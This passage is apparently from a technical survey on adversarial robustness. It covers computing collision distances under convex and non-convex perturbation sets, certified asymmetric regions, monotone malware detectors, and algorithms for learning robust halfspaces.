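In every case so far, the permitted pairs of budget and perturbation form a convex set, so one convex program finds the smallest budget. The set may not be convex if neighbourhoods grow differently with the budget. Suppose the attacker may multiply a positive number by any factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε, where ε is the budget. Starting from 1, a budget of 0 allows only the value 1, and a budget of 2 allows values up to 7.39. The midpoint of these two extremes has a budget of 1 and a value of 4.19, but a budget of 1 allows values only up to 2.72, so the set is not convex.

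For each fixed budget, however, the neighbourhood is an interval, and a larger budget gives a larger interval. These properties are enough for bisection, which repeatedly halves a range of candidates. *Disciplined Quasiconvex Programming* (Agrawal and Boyd, 2019) describes the method for quasiconvex functions. A function is quasiconvex if, for any given level, the points where its value is at or below that level form a convex set. The smallest budget that permits a given pair of perturbations is a quasiconvex function of that pair whenever the neighbourhoods are convex and nested.

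To find the collision distance, start with a budget that is too small and one that is large enough. Then test the budget halfway between them by solving one convex feasibility problem:

find p ∈ N(u) and q ∈ N(v) such that Lp = Lq.

If a solution exists, the tested budget becomes the new upper limit, or a smaller budget can if the solution also fits within it. If no solution exists, the tested budget becomes the new lower limit, because nesting rules out every smaller budget too.

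Let u = 1 and v = 3 again, with the multiplicative attacker and the identity as the feature extractor.

| Budget tested | Highest value for u | Lowest value for v | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.82 | no |
| 0.75 | 2.12 | 1.42 | yes |
| 0.625 | 1.87 | 1.61 | yes |
| 0.5625 | 1.76 | 1.71 | yes |
| 0.53125 | 1.70 | 1.76 | no |

Five tests narrow the range from between 0 and 1 to between 0.531 and 0.563, and ten would narrow it to a width of less than 0.001. The exact answer is ½ log 3 ≈ 0.549. In this example, we could also have taken logarithms of the inputs and used the midpoint rule. For a feature such as x₁ + 2x₂, logarithms would make the constraint nonlinear, but bisection still works.

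Bisection takes about log₂(r/t) tests to shrink a range of length r to length t, so each extra decimal digit means solving three or four more convex problems. If we have no upper limit, we can double the budget until a collision appears. Agrawal and Boyd recommend first checking that the problem has a solution. Otherwise the doubling could go on forever, as it would for two loan applicants whose dates of birth differ and can't change.

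### Certifying lopsided regions around an input

Much of the practical work on asymmetric neighbourhoods concerns classifiers that are already trained. Certifying a region around an input means proving that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in it. In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues illustrate the benefit of asymmetry with a classifier on [0, 1] whose label changes at 0.5. Around x = 0.3, the largest symmetric region with a constant label is [0.1, 0.5]. If the region can extend further on one side than the other, it grows to [0, 0.5], stopping at 0 only because the valid range ends there.

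Their method, Amoeba, gives every feature separate left and right limits and looks for the largest-volume box it can certify. It passes the limits through the network layer by layer. To find a lower limit for a weighted sum, it uses the lower limits of the inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of those with negative weights. This calculation works just as well when x is not in the middle of the box, which helps explain why asymmetry adds so little running time. On a fully connected Fashion-MNIST network, Amoeba took an average of 1.53 seconds per image, compared with 1.43 seconds for symmetric boxes with unequal sides and 1.23 seconds for boxes with equal sides.

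On that network, the geometric mean of the side lengths was 1.33 times that of the symmetric boxes with unequal sides and 1.41 times that of the boxes with equal sides. Over 784 pixels, a factor of 1.41 multiplies the volume by about 10^117, but this overstates the improvement because an attacker can still leave a very large box through its nearest side. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes a related distinction for its certified regions, where the smallest scale determines the guaranteed radius and the geometric mean of all the scales determines the volume. Amoeba also fits the box to the classifier, so the extra volume is useful only if it lies in directions the attacker can use.

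The word "asymmetric" has several meanings in this literature. The regions in the 2025 paper have a different scale for each dimension but are still origin-symmetric, so the earlier theory covers their shape. The same is true of the boxes with unequal sides that Liu, Tomioka and Cevher introduced in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023), the asymmetry is between the classes, only one of which gets a guarantee.

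Chen and colleagues instead rate how costly it is for an attacker to increase and to decrease each feature, and turn the ratings into a box around each training example. While training an ensemble of decision trees, their algorithm finds the examples that could cross a proposed split and puts them on whichever side makes the split worse. In detecting spam links on Twitter, the total cost of evading the best model was 10.6 times that of evading a normally trained one. Larger boxes generally reduced accuracy without necessarily adding robustness, so the ratings needed tuning.

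### Attackers who can only add

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue that the size of a change hardly matters to a malware author, because nobody looks at the program's code before running it, so they set no limit on the size of the perturbation. If the attacker can only increase each feature, the neighbourhood of x is the one-sided set of all points at least as large as x in every coordinate. This set is convex but unbounded.

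A detector is monotone if its score never falls when a feature increases. An attacker who can only increase features can't evade a monotone detector, since every permitted change leaves the score the same or raises it. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features.

The guarantee can make detection worse. With 40 hand-picked features of Windows programs, requiring gradient-boosted trees to be monotone reduced their AUC, the probability of ranking a random malicious program above a random benign one, from 92.3% to 76.2%. The unconstrained trees had already withstood eight automated attacks on 99% of the malware tested, but the monotone trees are safe from every attack that only increases the features.

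The features matter as much as the detector. On EMBER, a standard set of thousands of features, the monotone trees resisted attacks on only 73.5% of the malware. EMBER includes histograms, and an attacker can lower one entry of a histogram by adding content that counts towards the others.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce this drawback for Android malware detection. Their network turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position, and adds these values with nonnegative weights to get a score. Adding a feature can't lower any of these values, so it can't lower the score. In tests covering 30 months of apps, none of five attacks evaded the detector. When the weights were unrestricted, the strongest attack succeeded about 96% of the time.

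When nobody attacks, the monotone detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms) of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the unrestricted version. It scored lower because harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour. The best earlier monotone detector in the comparison scored 23.9%.

Some of the remaining errors are collisions, where a benign app has all the features of a malicious one. An attacker can add the missing features to the malware and make the two identical, so a monotone detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues found collisions for 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 features, and 3% when it used every feature.

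## Which convex sets can be optimised over efficiently

Convex neighbourhoods and linear features always lead to a convex program. Some convex programs are NP-hard, so Bhagoji and colleagues require a set B that allows efficient optimisation. Nearly every convex set that researchers use in practice qualifies, because we can write it in a form that standard solvers accept.

Let c = L(v − u)/2. The reduced program for linear features is then

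min ε subject to δ ∈ εB, Lδ = c.

Only the condition δ ∈ εB changes from one set to another.

| Set B | How to write δ ∈ εB | Type of program | Dual norm of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ ball | −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε | linear | sum of the absolute weights |
| l1 ball | −tᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ tᵢ and t₁ + … + t_d ≤ ε | linear | largest absolute weight |
| Polytope with sides aⱼ·z ≤ bⱼ | aⱼ·δ ≤ εbⱼ | linear | value of another linear program |
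| Polytope with corners pⱼ | δ = Σ λⱼpⱼ, λⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ λⱼ = ε | linear | largest w·pⱼ |
| 1-Wasserstein ball | moving brightness at a total cost of at most ε produces δ | linear | steepest change in weight between two pixels |
| l2 ball | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε | second-order cone | ‖w‖₂ |
| Ellipsoid ‖Mz‖₂ ≤ 1 | ‖Mδ‖₂ ≤ ε | second-order cone | √(wᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹w) |
| Group-norm ball | ‖δ_g‖₂ ≤ t_g for each group g, and Σ t_g ≤ ε | second-order cone | largest ‖w_g‖₂ |
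| Spectral-norm ball | [εI, Δ; Δᵀ, εI] ⪰ 0 | semidefinite | nuclear norm |
| Nuclear-norm ball | [P, Δ; Δᵀ, Q] ⪰ 0 and tr P + tr Q ≤ 2ε | semidefinite | spectral norm |

We can also combine rows. If the attacker must satisfy both an l2 limit and an l∞ limit, the program includes both constraints. If the attacker can add faint noise everywhere and a larger change to a few pixels, we write δ as the sum of two perturbations and constrain each one. When B is not symmetric, we apply the same constraints to δ and δ′ separately.

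### Polytopes

A polytope is a bounded set with flat sides. We can describe one by listing its sides or its corners. With the corners, the reduced program looks for the cheapest mixture of them:

min λ₁ + … + λ_N subject to λ₁Lp₁ + … + λ_N Lp_N = c, λⱼ ≥ 0.

This form suits an attacker who can blend patterns from a catalogue, such as scratches and smudges. In the running example, L = (1, 2) and c = 2. If the corners are ±(3, 0) and ±(1, 1.5), they change the feature by ±3 and ±4 respectively. The attacker needs only half of the pattern (1, 1.5), so the collision distance is ½.

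A set's list of corners can be far longer than its list of sides, or the reverse. In 784 dimensions, the l∞ ball has 1,568 sides and 2^784 corners, while the l1 ball has 1,568 corners and 2^784 sides. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the length of the description is useless if the description has 2^784 lines. The formulation in the l1 row of the table needs only 1,569 inequalities because it adds 784 unknowns tᵢ, which limit the sizes of the individual changes.

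### Ellipsoids and groups of coordinates

A second-order cone program may also contain constraints that require the Euclidean length of one linear expression to be at most the value of another. The ice-cream cone for l2 budgets is the simplest case. For other rational p above 1, we can split the lp constraint into several constraints of this kind.

The change of variables that extends the l2 formula to ellipsoids also gives an explicit answer in terms of L and M. Let W = (MᵀM)⁻¹ and suppose that the rows of L are linearly independent. Then

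collision distance = √(cᵀ(LWLᵀ)⁻¹c), with δ = WLᵀ(LWLᵀ)⁻¹c.

For the ellipse z₁²/4 + z₂² ≤ 1, W is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. In the running example LWLᵀ is 8, so the collision distance is 2/√8 ≈ 0.71 and u moves to (1, 0.5). This distance is smaller than the 0.89 for the l2 disc because the ellipse contains the disc.

Group norms treat several coordinates as a unit. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so we can measure each pixel's colour change by its Euclidean length and add up the lengths. With a single feature, the best attack under this norm changes only the pixel whose three weights have the greatest Euclidean length. Using the maximum instead of the sum limits each pixel's colour change separately, so the best attack changes every pixel that has a nonzero weight.

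### Matrix norms

An image is also a matrix, and so is a perturbation Δ of it. The spectral norm of Δ is its largest singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of all its singular values.

Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 gives a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, 2.8, so its nuclear and spectral norms are both 2.8. Changing only the 28 diagonal pixels by 0.1 gives 28 singular values of 0.1, so the nuclear norm is still 2.8 but the spectral norm is 0.1. A nuclear-norm budget therefore favours simple changes to the whole picture, such as brightening it or adding stripes, whereas a spectral-norm budget allows many unrelated changes at once.

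Both norms lead to semidefinite programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints, and also require certain symmetric matrices to be positive semidefinite (written ⪰ 0 in the table). A symmetric matrix S is positive semidefinite if xᵀSx ≥ 0 for every vector x. In the nuclear row, P and Q are extra unknown symmetric matrices, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a 28 × 28 image, P and Q add 812 unknowns.

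### Moving brightness between pixels

The 1-Wasserstein distance handles small shifts of a picture better than the lp norms do. Suppose an attacker turns one image into another of equal total brightness by moving brightness between pixels. Multiply each amount moved by the distance it travels, and add up the results. The 1-Wasserstein distance between the two images is the smallest total the attacker can achieve.

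This cost depends only on the difference δ between the images. Brightness that both images share at a pixel can stay where it is, because the triangle inequality for distances between pixels implies that moving it never lowers the cost. Reversing every movement turns δ into −δ at the same cost, so the convex set of permitted perturbations is symmetric about the origin. The set is a polytope whose corners correspond to moving 1/d units of brightness between two pixels at distance d.

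If we measure distance in horizontal and vertical steps, brightness only needs to move between neighbouring pixels. The linear program for a 28 × 28 image then has 3,024 possible movements instead of 613,872.

The set is not absorbing, because the attacker cannot change the total brightness. If the features are injective, two images with different totals therefore cannot collide. Brightness also cannot be negative, so the attacker can't take any from a black pixel, which is a bigger complication.

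Suppose an image has three pixels in a row, and the only feature is x₂ + 3x₃. Let u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0), whose feature values are 0 and 1. The steepest change in weight is 2, between the last two pixels, so the formula for a single feature gives a collision distance of 1/(2·2) = 0.25. But that attack moves u to (1, −0.25, 0.25), which has a negative pixel. If brightness must stay non-negative, the best attack on u moves brightness from the first pixel to the third, which raises the feature by 1.5 per unit of budget. The best attack on v moves brightness from the second pixel to the first, which lowers the feature by 1 per unit. The two values are equal when 1.5ε = 1 − ε, at a budget of ε = 0.4.

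Non-negativity makes the neighbourhood depend on the image, as the limits on pixel values did in the previous section. We therefore have to go back to the program with two perturbations, which is still linear.

### Three kinds of oracle

For some sets there is no convenient list of constraints, but there is a procedure that answers questions about the set. Such a procedure is called an oracle, and there are three important types:

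- A membership oracle takes a point z and reports whether z is in B.
- A separation oracle does the same, but if z is outside B, it also returns a vector w such that w·z′ ≤ w·z for every z′ in B.
- A linear-optimisation oracle takes a vector w and returns a point of B where w·z is largest. In other words, it computes the dual norm of w.

The l1 ball has an easy separation oracle despite its 2^784 sides. The oracle adds up the absolute values of the coordinates of z, and if the total exceeds 1, it returns the signs of the coordinates as w.

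Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved in the 1980s that any one of these oracles yields the other two in polynomial time if B contains a known ball around the origin and lies inside another known ball. The oracles may make small errors near the boundary of B.

They used the ellipsoid method to get from separation to optimisation. It starts with a ball that contains B and tests the centre. If the centre is outside B, the separating hyperplane rules out at least half of the ball. If the centre is in B, the method rules out the half where w·z is smaller. It then finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half and repeats the test. Each step shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), which is only about 0.06% in 784 dimensions. The number of steps is polynomial but large, so practical solvers use other methods. Bhagoji and colleagues used CVXOPT, which solves cone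 programs with an interior-point method.

A linear-optimisation oracle for B can be converted into a separation oracle for B using the dual ball, which is the unit ball of the dual norm. If the dual norm of w exceeds 1 and q maximises w·z over z in B, then w·q > 1. Every w′ in the dual ball satisfies w′·q ≤ 1, so q separates w from the dual ball. A linear-optimisation oracle for B is therefore a separation oracle for the dual ball. The ellipsoid method uses this separation oracle to optimise linear functions over the dual ball, and by the same argument this gives a separation oracle for B.

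Given a membership test for B, we can calculate the gauge of any point by bisection on the scaling factor. The gauge is convex, so its slope at a point outside B gives a separating hyperplane. Estimating the slope takes some care because the gauge can have kinks.

Let B be bounded and absorbing, with known inner and outer balls. The condition in the 2023 paper then has to mean that B has a polynomial-time oracle of at least one of the three types. With such an oracle, the ellipsoid method finds the collision distance for every linear f to any requested accuracy. Conversely, a method that works for every linear f can test membership in B, because when f is the identity, the collision distance between −z and z is the gauge of z.

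### Finding a robust halfspace

Separation oracles also help to find a robust halfspace efficiently, a problem that the bound on the adversarial VC dimension leaves open. Montasser and colleagues solve it when some halfspace is robustly correct on every training example, assuming only that the neighbourhoods are convex and have an efficient separation oracle. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension and the number of bits.

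The proof uses two nested searches. The inner search takes weights w and an example x with label y = ±1, and looks for a successful attack, which is a point z in N(x) with y(w·z) ≤ 0. N(x) and the set of points satisfying this inequality are both convex and have separation oracles, so their intersection does too. The ellipsoid method either finds a point in the intersection or shows that none exists.

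The outer search looks for a weight vector that is robustly correct on every example. These vectors form a convex set, because averaging two of them keeps every score on the right side of 0. For each candidate w, the algorithm runs the inner search on every example. If an attack z succeeds against w on an example with label y, then every robustly correct w′ satisfies y(w′·z) > 0 and w does not, which gives a separating hyperplane for the outer search.

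For example, suppose x = (2, 1) has label +1, the attacker has an l∞ budget of ½, and the candidate is w = (1, −1). The score of x is 1, but the attacker can move x to z = (1.5, 1.5), where the score is 0, which counts as an error. Any robust w′ must have a positive score at z, so the algorithm discards all weights with w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. It only has to find perturbations that make some candidate err, so it never has to list every allowed perturbation.

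The ellipsoid method needs on the order of d²b queries for each search, where b is the number of bits. Montasser and colleagues combine this algorithm with the bound on the VC dimension to get an efficient learner for every closed, convex, origin-symmetric B that has an efficient separation oracle. The method also works for a halfspace over a fixed nonlinear feature map, but it then needs a separation oracle for the convex hull of the features the attacker can produce, and that oracle may be hard to get.

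Efficient robust learning requires a simple model. Montasser and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under a standard assumption, robust learning becomes intractable when a quadratic function replaces the linear score. This holds even when the perturbation set is the l∞ ball and some quadratic classifier labels the data robustly.

### Evaluating the robust loss is as hard as separation

Montasser and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose N(x) is convex and bounded, and we have an efficient procedure that checks, for any halfspace with weights w and intercept b₀, whether an attacker can make the halfspace mislabel x. Then we can use this procedure to build an efficient approximate separation oracle for N(x).

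Let K be the set of halfspaces that label all of N(x) positive. K is convex, and the procedure is a membership oracle for it. We can turn this oracle into an approximate separation oracle with error τ, using on the order of db log(d/τ) queries.

Given a point z, we then use the ellipsoid method to search K for a halfspace that labels z negative. If the search finds one, the halfspace's boundary separates z from N(x), up to the permitted error. If no such halfspace exists, z must be in N(x) or very close to it, because a hyperplane can separate a convex set from any point outside it.

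So anyone who can efficiently test halfspaces for robustness can also solve the separation problem approximately. Because the theorem is about evaluation, it leaves open whether a learner could find one robust halfspace without being able to evaluate all the others.

### When some labels are wrong

The outer search relies on every label being correct. A few wrong labels can leave no halfspace that satisfies all the inequalities, and the ellipsoid method then reports only that no solution exists.

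Montasser and colleagues solve the problem for random label noise, where each label flips independently with the same probability κ < ½. Their algorithm covers lp balls with p ≥ 1. By the distance formula, an attacker with budget ε succeeds exactly when the signed distance s of the example from the boundary is at most ε. The algorithm therefore has to find a halfspace with few signed distances at or below ε. Counting them directly gives a non-convex objective, so it minimises a convex loss instead:

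- (1 − λ)(1 − s/ε) if s ≤ ε,
- λ(1 − s/ε) if s > ε.

Without noise, λ can be 0, which gives a scaled version of the hinge loss from support vector machines. The loss is then 0 for every example on the correct side of the boundary and more than ε from it. With noise, λ = 0 would fail, because an example far on the correct side has a large loss whenever its label is flipped. The algorithm therefore sets λ slightly above κ, so that the loss for an unflipped label keeps falling slowly beyond distance ε. Averaged over the noise, this decrease nearly cancels the loss from flipped labels for examples far from the boundary.

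Noise weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, if some halfspace is robust to budget ε on the true labels, the algorithm is only guaranteed to find one that is robust to budget ε/2, or to any other fixed fraction of ε, with an error rate close to κ on the noisy labels. Second, the running time is polynomial in 1/ε, for inputs scaled to have lp norm at most 1. Dividing the budget by 1,000 could therefore multiply the running time by a power of 1,000, whereas without noise it adds only a few bits to the data.

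If the label errors can follow any pattern, finding a halfspace that does noticeably better than guessing is intractable under standard assumptions, even without an attacker. For l2 budgets, Montasser and colleagues cite a result that the complexity of finding a nearly optimal robust halfspace is exponential in 1/ε. This difficulty comes from the labels, since the l2 ball is among the easiest sets to optimise over.

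### A symmetric convex set with NP-hard membership

Some sets satisfy every condition on B and still have no efficient oracle unless P = NP. The standard example is the unit ball of the infinity-to-1 norm, which measures a matrix Z by

‖Z‖_{∞→1} = max {Σ yᵢZᵢⱼxⱼ : every xⱼ and yᵢ is 1 or −1}.

The norm of a perturbation matrix is the largest total its entries can reach when we flip the signs of whole rows and columns. This is within a factor of 4 of the largest total change in any block, meaning the entries where a chosen set of rows meets a chosen set of columns. If the matrix being perturbed records the links in a social network, a budget in this norm limits how far an attacker can change the number of links between any two groups of people.

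The unit ball is closed, bounded, convex, origin-symmetric and absorbing, but testing membership in it is hard. For any graph, let Z be the matrix with one row for each edge and one column for each vertex, where each row has 1 at one end of the edge, −1 at the other end and 0 elsewhere. The signs xⱼ split the vertices into two groups. With the best choice of yᵢ, a row contributes 2 if its edge joins the two groups and 0 otherwise. The norm is therefore twice the largest number of edges that any split can cut, and Z/(2k) is in the unit ball exactly when no split cuts more than k edges. Testing membership for different values of k would therefore give the size of the largest cut, which is NP-hard to find. Tolerating small errors doesn't help, because the number of cut edges is a whole number.

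If the features are the matrix entries themselves, the collision distance between two matrices is half the norm of their difference, so it is NP-hard to compute. The difficulty also depends on the features. If f keeps only one entry of the matrix, the collision distance is half the difference in that entry, which is easy to compute.

Having exponentially many sides does not by itself make membership in a ball hard to check. The l1 ball and the infinity-to-1 ball both have exponentially many sides, but the l1 ball can be described with polynomially many inequalities by adding extra variables. No efficient method can produce such a description for the infinity-to-1 ball unless P = NP.

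A semidefinite program gives a good approximation by replacing each sign with a unit vector and each product yᵢxⱼ with the dot product of two such vectors. Signs are a special case of unit vectors, so the maximum can only rise, and Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that it rises by a factor of less than 1.783. The new maximum is also a norm. To use it in the reduced program, we take the nuclear-norm row of the table and require P and Q to be diagonal.

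For a triangle graph, the largest cut has two edges, so the norm of Z is 4 and the collision distance between Z and the zero matrix is 2. The best unit vectors for the three vertices point 120 degrees apart and give 3√3 ≈ 5.20, so the approximate distance is 2.60. Dividing this by 1.783 gives a lower bound of 1.46 on the true distance.

The same factor applies to the collision distance for every linear f. Because the approximation never underestimates the distance, a conflict graph based on it has no false edges, and the minimum loss for that graph is still a valid lower bound.

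### What strongly polynomial linear programming changes

The running time of the algorithm for robust halfspaces depends on the number of bits in the input. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2020 that this dependence is unavoidable, even without an attacker, unless someone finds a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Whether one exists was still open when Natura (2026) proved that a polyhedron can be crossed in a polynomial number of steps if a step may cut through the interior instead of following an edge. Natura pointed out that an algorithm for finding such short routes would settle the question.

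OpenAI's deterministic algorithm, whose release Kalai dates to 24 November 2026, solves the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has formalised the key claims of its paper in the proof checker Lean.

For polyhedral neighbourhoods, such as those defined by l∞ or l1 budgets, the number of arithmetic operations now has a bound that depends only on the size of the linear program. With an l∞ budget and the 300-unit layer, for example, the bound is the same whether the weights have 16 bits or 64.

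It also goes for robust halfspaces when the neighbourhoods are polytopes. With an l∞ budget, for instance, a single linear program looks for w and t such that

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε(t₁ + … + t_d) ≥ 1 for every example, and −tⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ tⱼ for every coordinate.

The new algorithm was not needed in one case, computing the 1-Wasserstein distance between two given images. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, and strongly polynomial algorithms for such problems date from the 1980s.

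An algorithm's running time depends on the length of the numbers it computes as well as the number of operations. A program that squares a number n times performs only n operations, but the result can have about 2^n digits. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) explains that an algorithm can need few iterations and still fail to be strongly polynomial for this reason. The full definition of strongly polynomial therefore also requires the intermediate numbers to stay reasonably short.

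The result doesn't make existing solvers faster. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, is still one of the most widely used. Huiberts said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) that "nobody's seen it not be fast". In its textbook form, the method moves along the edges of a polyhedron from corner to corner. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released on the same day, rules out a polynomial bound for that version. But Huiberts points out that real implementations work differently. Many shift the constraints slightly, and she and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts can run in polynomial time.

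The new algorithm doesn't directly help with budgets that have curved boundaries. An l2 ball or an ellipsoid didn't need it, because Gaussian elimination computes the squared distance cᵀ(LWLᵀ)⁻¹c in a number of operations that depends only on the dimensions. Group norms and the spectral and nuclear norms generally have no such formula, and their guarantees still depend on the number of bits in the data and the accuracy required.

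## Non-convex neighbourhoods

The set of inputs an attacker can reach by repainting five pixels, tilting a photograph or swapping words for synonyms is not convex. Shifting a picture also produces a non-convex set, because the average of a picture and a shifted copy is a double image rather than another shift. Whether we can still find the smallest perturbation efficiently depends on the shape of the neighbourhood and on which classifiers may be applied to the features.

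### Halfspaces and the convex hull

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and consists of all weighted averages of its points. Montasser and colleagues observe that a halfspace labels every point of N(x) correctly exactly when it labels every point of the hull of N(x) correctly. If it labels the whole hull correctly, it also labels N(x) correctly, because the hull contains N(x). Conversely, the score of a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores, so if every score in N(x) has the right sign, so does every score in the hull.

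For halfspaces, we can therefore replace any neighbourhood with its convex hull. The algorithm for finding a robust halfspace still works if we have a separation oracle for the hull. To test a given halfspace, we only need to maximise a linear function over N(x), because the maximum over the hull is the same. This is often easy. For example, the hull of the lp "ball" with p below 1 is the l1 ball, so the best attack changes only the coordinate with the largest weight.

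### Arbitrary classifiers

The convex hull is misleading if the classifier can be any function. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 have different labels and the attacker must move a number by exactly 1, so that N(x) = {x − 1, x + 1}. Then 0 becomes −1 or 1, and 1 becomes 0 or 2. These sets don't overlap, and a classifier that gives one label to odd numbers and the other to even numbers is always right about both inputs. But their convex hulls, [−1, 1] and [0, 2], do overlap, so no threshold classifier is robustly right about both.

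The conflict graph of Bhagoji and colleagues works for any non-empty neighbourhoods, but some of its edges may be false if we draw them using convex hulls. In this example, the hulls give a least loss of 1/2, while the true value is 0. The hull test is reliable only for ruling out edges, since neighbourhoods can't intersect if their hulls don't.

These neighbourhoods are also not nested. With N(x) = {x − ε, x + ε}, the inputs 0 and 1 collide only at a budget of ½, so bisection can fail. The other neighbourhoods in this section grow with the budget, but the difficulty of the computation varies a lot.

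| Neighbourhood | Best attack on a halfspace | Collision when the classifier sees the full input | Collision with linear features |
|---|---|---|---|
| lp with p below 1 | change the coordinate with the largest weight | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | strongly NP-hard |
| At most k changed coordinates | sort the coordinates | count the differences | NP-hard |
| Union of m convex sets | m maximisations | m² convex programs | m² convex programs |
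| Rotations and shifts | search a grid | search a grid | search a grid |
| Substitutes for each coordinate | choose the best substitute for each | compare the lists of substitutes | NP-hard |

### lp costs with p below 1

For p below 1, the ℓp formula gives a smaller value when a change is concentrated in a few coordinates than when the same total change is spread over many. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, describe a limit on this value as a "soft" version of a limit on the number of changed pixels, because the attacker can also alter further pixels slightly without each one counting as a whole changed pixel. The formula violates the triangle inequality, but the sum |δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p, without the final root, satisfies it and can be used to measure the size of δ.

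When the classifier sees the full input, meeting at the midpoint can double the budget, as in the earlier example with a difference of (1, 1). The reason is that dividing a change between the two inputs raises its total cost:

s^p + (a − s)^p > a^p for 0 < s < a.

The two perturbations together therefore cost at least as much as the whole difference v − u, and the more expensive one costs at least half of that. The attacker achieves exactly half if the coordinates can be shared out, undivided, so that both inputs pay the same. Take p = ½ and v − u = (9, 4, 1), where the coordinates cost 3, 2 and 1. If u changes the first coordinate and v changes the other two, each perturbation costs 3, which corresponds to a budget of 3² = 9. Meeting at the midpoint takes a budget of 18. (If the inputs differ in only one coordinate, the midpoint is still the best choice.)

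The partition problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums, is NP-hard. For any such list, we can construct two inputs whose coordinates differ by the squares of the numbers. With p = ½, we can tell from their collision distance whether an equal split exists. So computing the collision distance is NP-hard even when the features are the input itself. If B is convex and symmetric, we only need to halve a gauge in this case.

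This kind of hardness is mild because it depends on numbers with many digits. The attacker never gains by dividing more than one coordinate, so an algorithm can approximate the collision distance to within any fixed percentage in polynomial time by building a table of slightly rounded achievable sums.

Linear features make the problem harder. If only u can move, the attacker needs the smallest δ with Lδ = L(v − u). Ge, Jiang and Ye prove in *A Note on the Complexity of Lp Minimization* that this problem is strongly NP-hard for every fixed p between 0 and 1, so it is hard even when all the numbers are small.

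The proof starts from the strongly NP-hard problem of dividing 3m numbers into m groups of three with equal sums. The unknowns are the fractions of each number that go to each group. Linear equations require the fractions of each number to add up to 1 and every group to have the right total. By the inequality above, each number adds at least 1 to the objective, and exactly 1 only if the whole number goes to a single group. The minimum of the objective is therefore 3m exactly when the numbers can be divided as required.

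The problem stays hard when the attacker can perturb both inputs. If L contains two separate copies of the equations, the combined size of the two perturbations must be at least twice the minimum for a single copy, so at least one perturbation must be at least as large as that minimum. The attacker can attain this bound by assigning one copy to each input.

Local minima, by contrast, are easy to find. Ge and colleagues show that they are the basic solutions, which use only linearly independent columns of the matrix, and there can be exponentially many. Typical problems may also be easier than the worst ones. Ge and colleagues tried to recover a hidden vector with four nonzero entries from 30 equations in 120 unknowns. With sparse binary matrices, their method for p = ½ succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for the linear program for p = 1.

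Certifying a classifier against these attackers can also be practical. Levine and Feizi divide the range of each pixel into bins of random width and position, give a network only the bin that each pixel falls into, and average the network's scores over the random choices. They choose the distribution of widths so that two values at distance s fall into different bins with probability proportional to s^p. The probability that a perturbation changes any bin is then at most proportional to the sum of s^p over all pixels, where s is the change in each pixel. This limits how much the average score can change. For ordinary digital images, they replace the random choices with a fixed list, which makes the guarantee exact. The method works on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

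### A limited number of changed coordinates

If the attacker may change at most k coordinates by any amount and the classifier sees the full input, testing for a collision takes one pass through the data. Two inputs can collide exactly when they differ in at most 2k coordinates, because the attacker can copy values from each input to the other in half of the coordinates where they differ. Limits on pixel values don't affect this test, since the copied values are already valid.

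In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) derive the exact convex hull of the ℓ0 neighbourhood of x, in which at most k coordinates may change, for inputs with a valid range. Each coordinate's change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, and the hull consists of all valid inputs for which these fractions add up to at most k. If every coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and x = 0, the hull is the intersection of the box of valid inputs with the ℓ1 ball of radius k around x.

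A black image of 784 pixels and a uniform dark grey image in which every pixel is 0.1 differ in every pixel, so their neighbourhoods don't intersect until the attacker can change 392 pixels. But the convex hulls of these neighbourhoods already overlap at 72 pixels, when the attacker can raise the total brightness of the black image to 72 and lower that of the grey image from 78.4 to 71.2. No halfspace can then classify both images correctly and robustly. A classifier that counts the pixels with a value of exactly 0.1 can do so until the attacker can change 392 pixels.

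We can find the best attack on a given halfspace by calculating how far each coordinate could lower the score, sorting the results and changing the k coordinates that lower it most. In an example by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, the weights are (2, −3, 7), the input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and each coordinate must stay between −1 and 1. The score is 3.95, and the coordinates can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. An attacker who may change two coordinates therefore changes the second and third, which reduces the score to −10.6.

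Without the box in the description of the hull, the attacker could use the whole allowance on the last coordinate, which would give −19.15. Allowing all three coordinates to change gives only −12. In high dimensions, the set without the box has almost the same volume as the hull, but its few extra corners stick out so far that the bounds are much worse.

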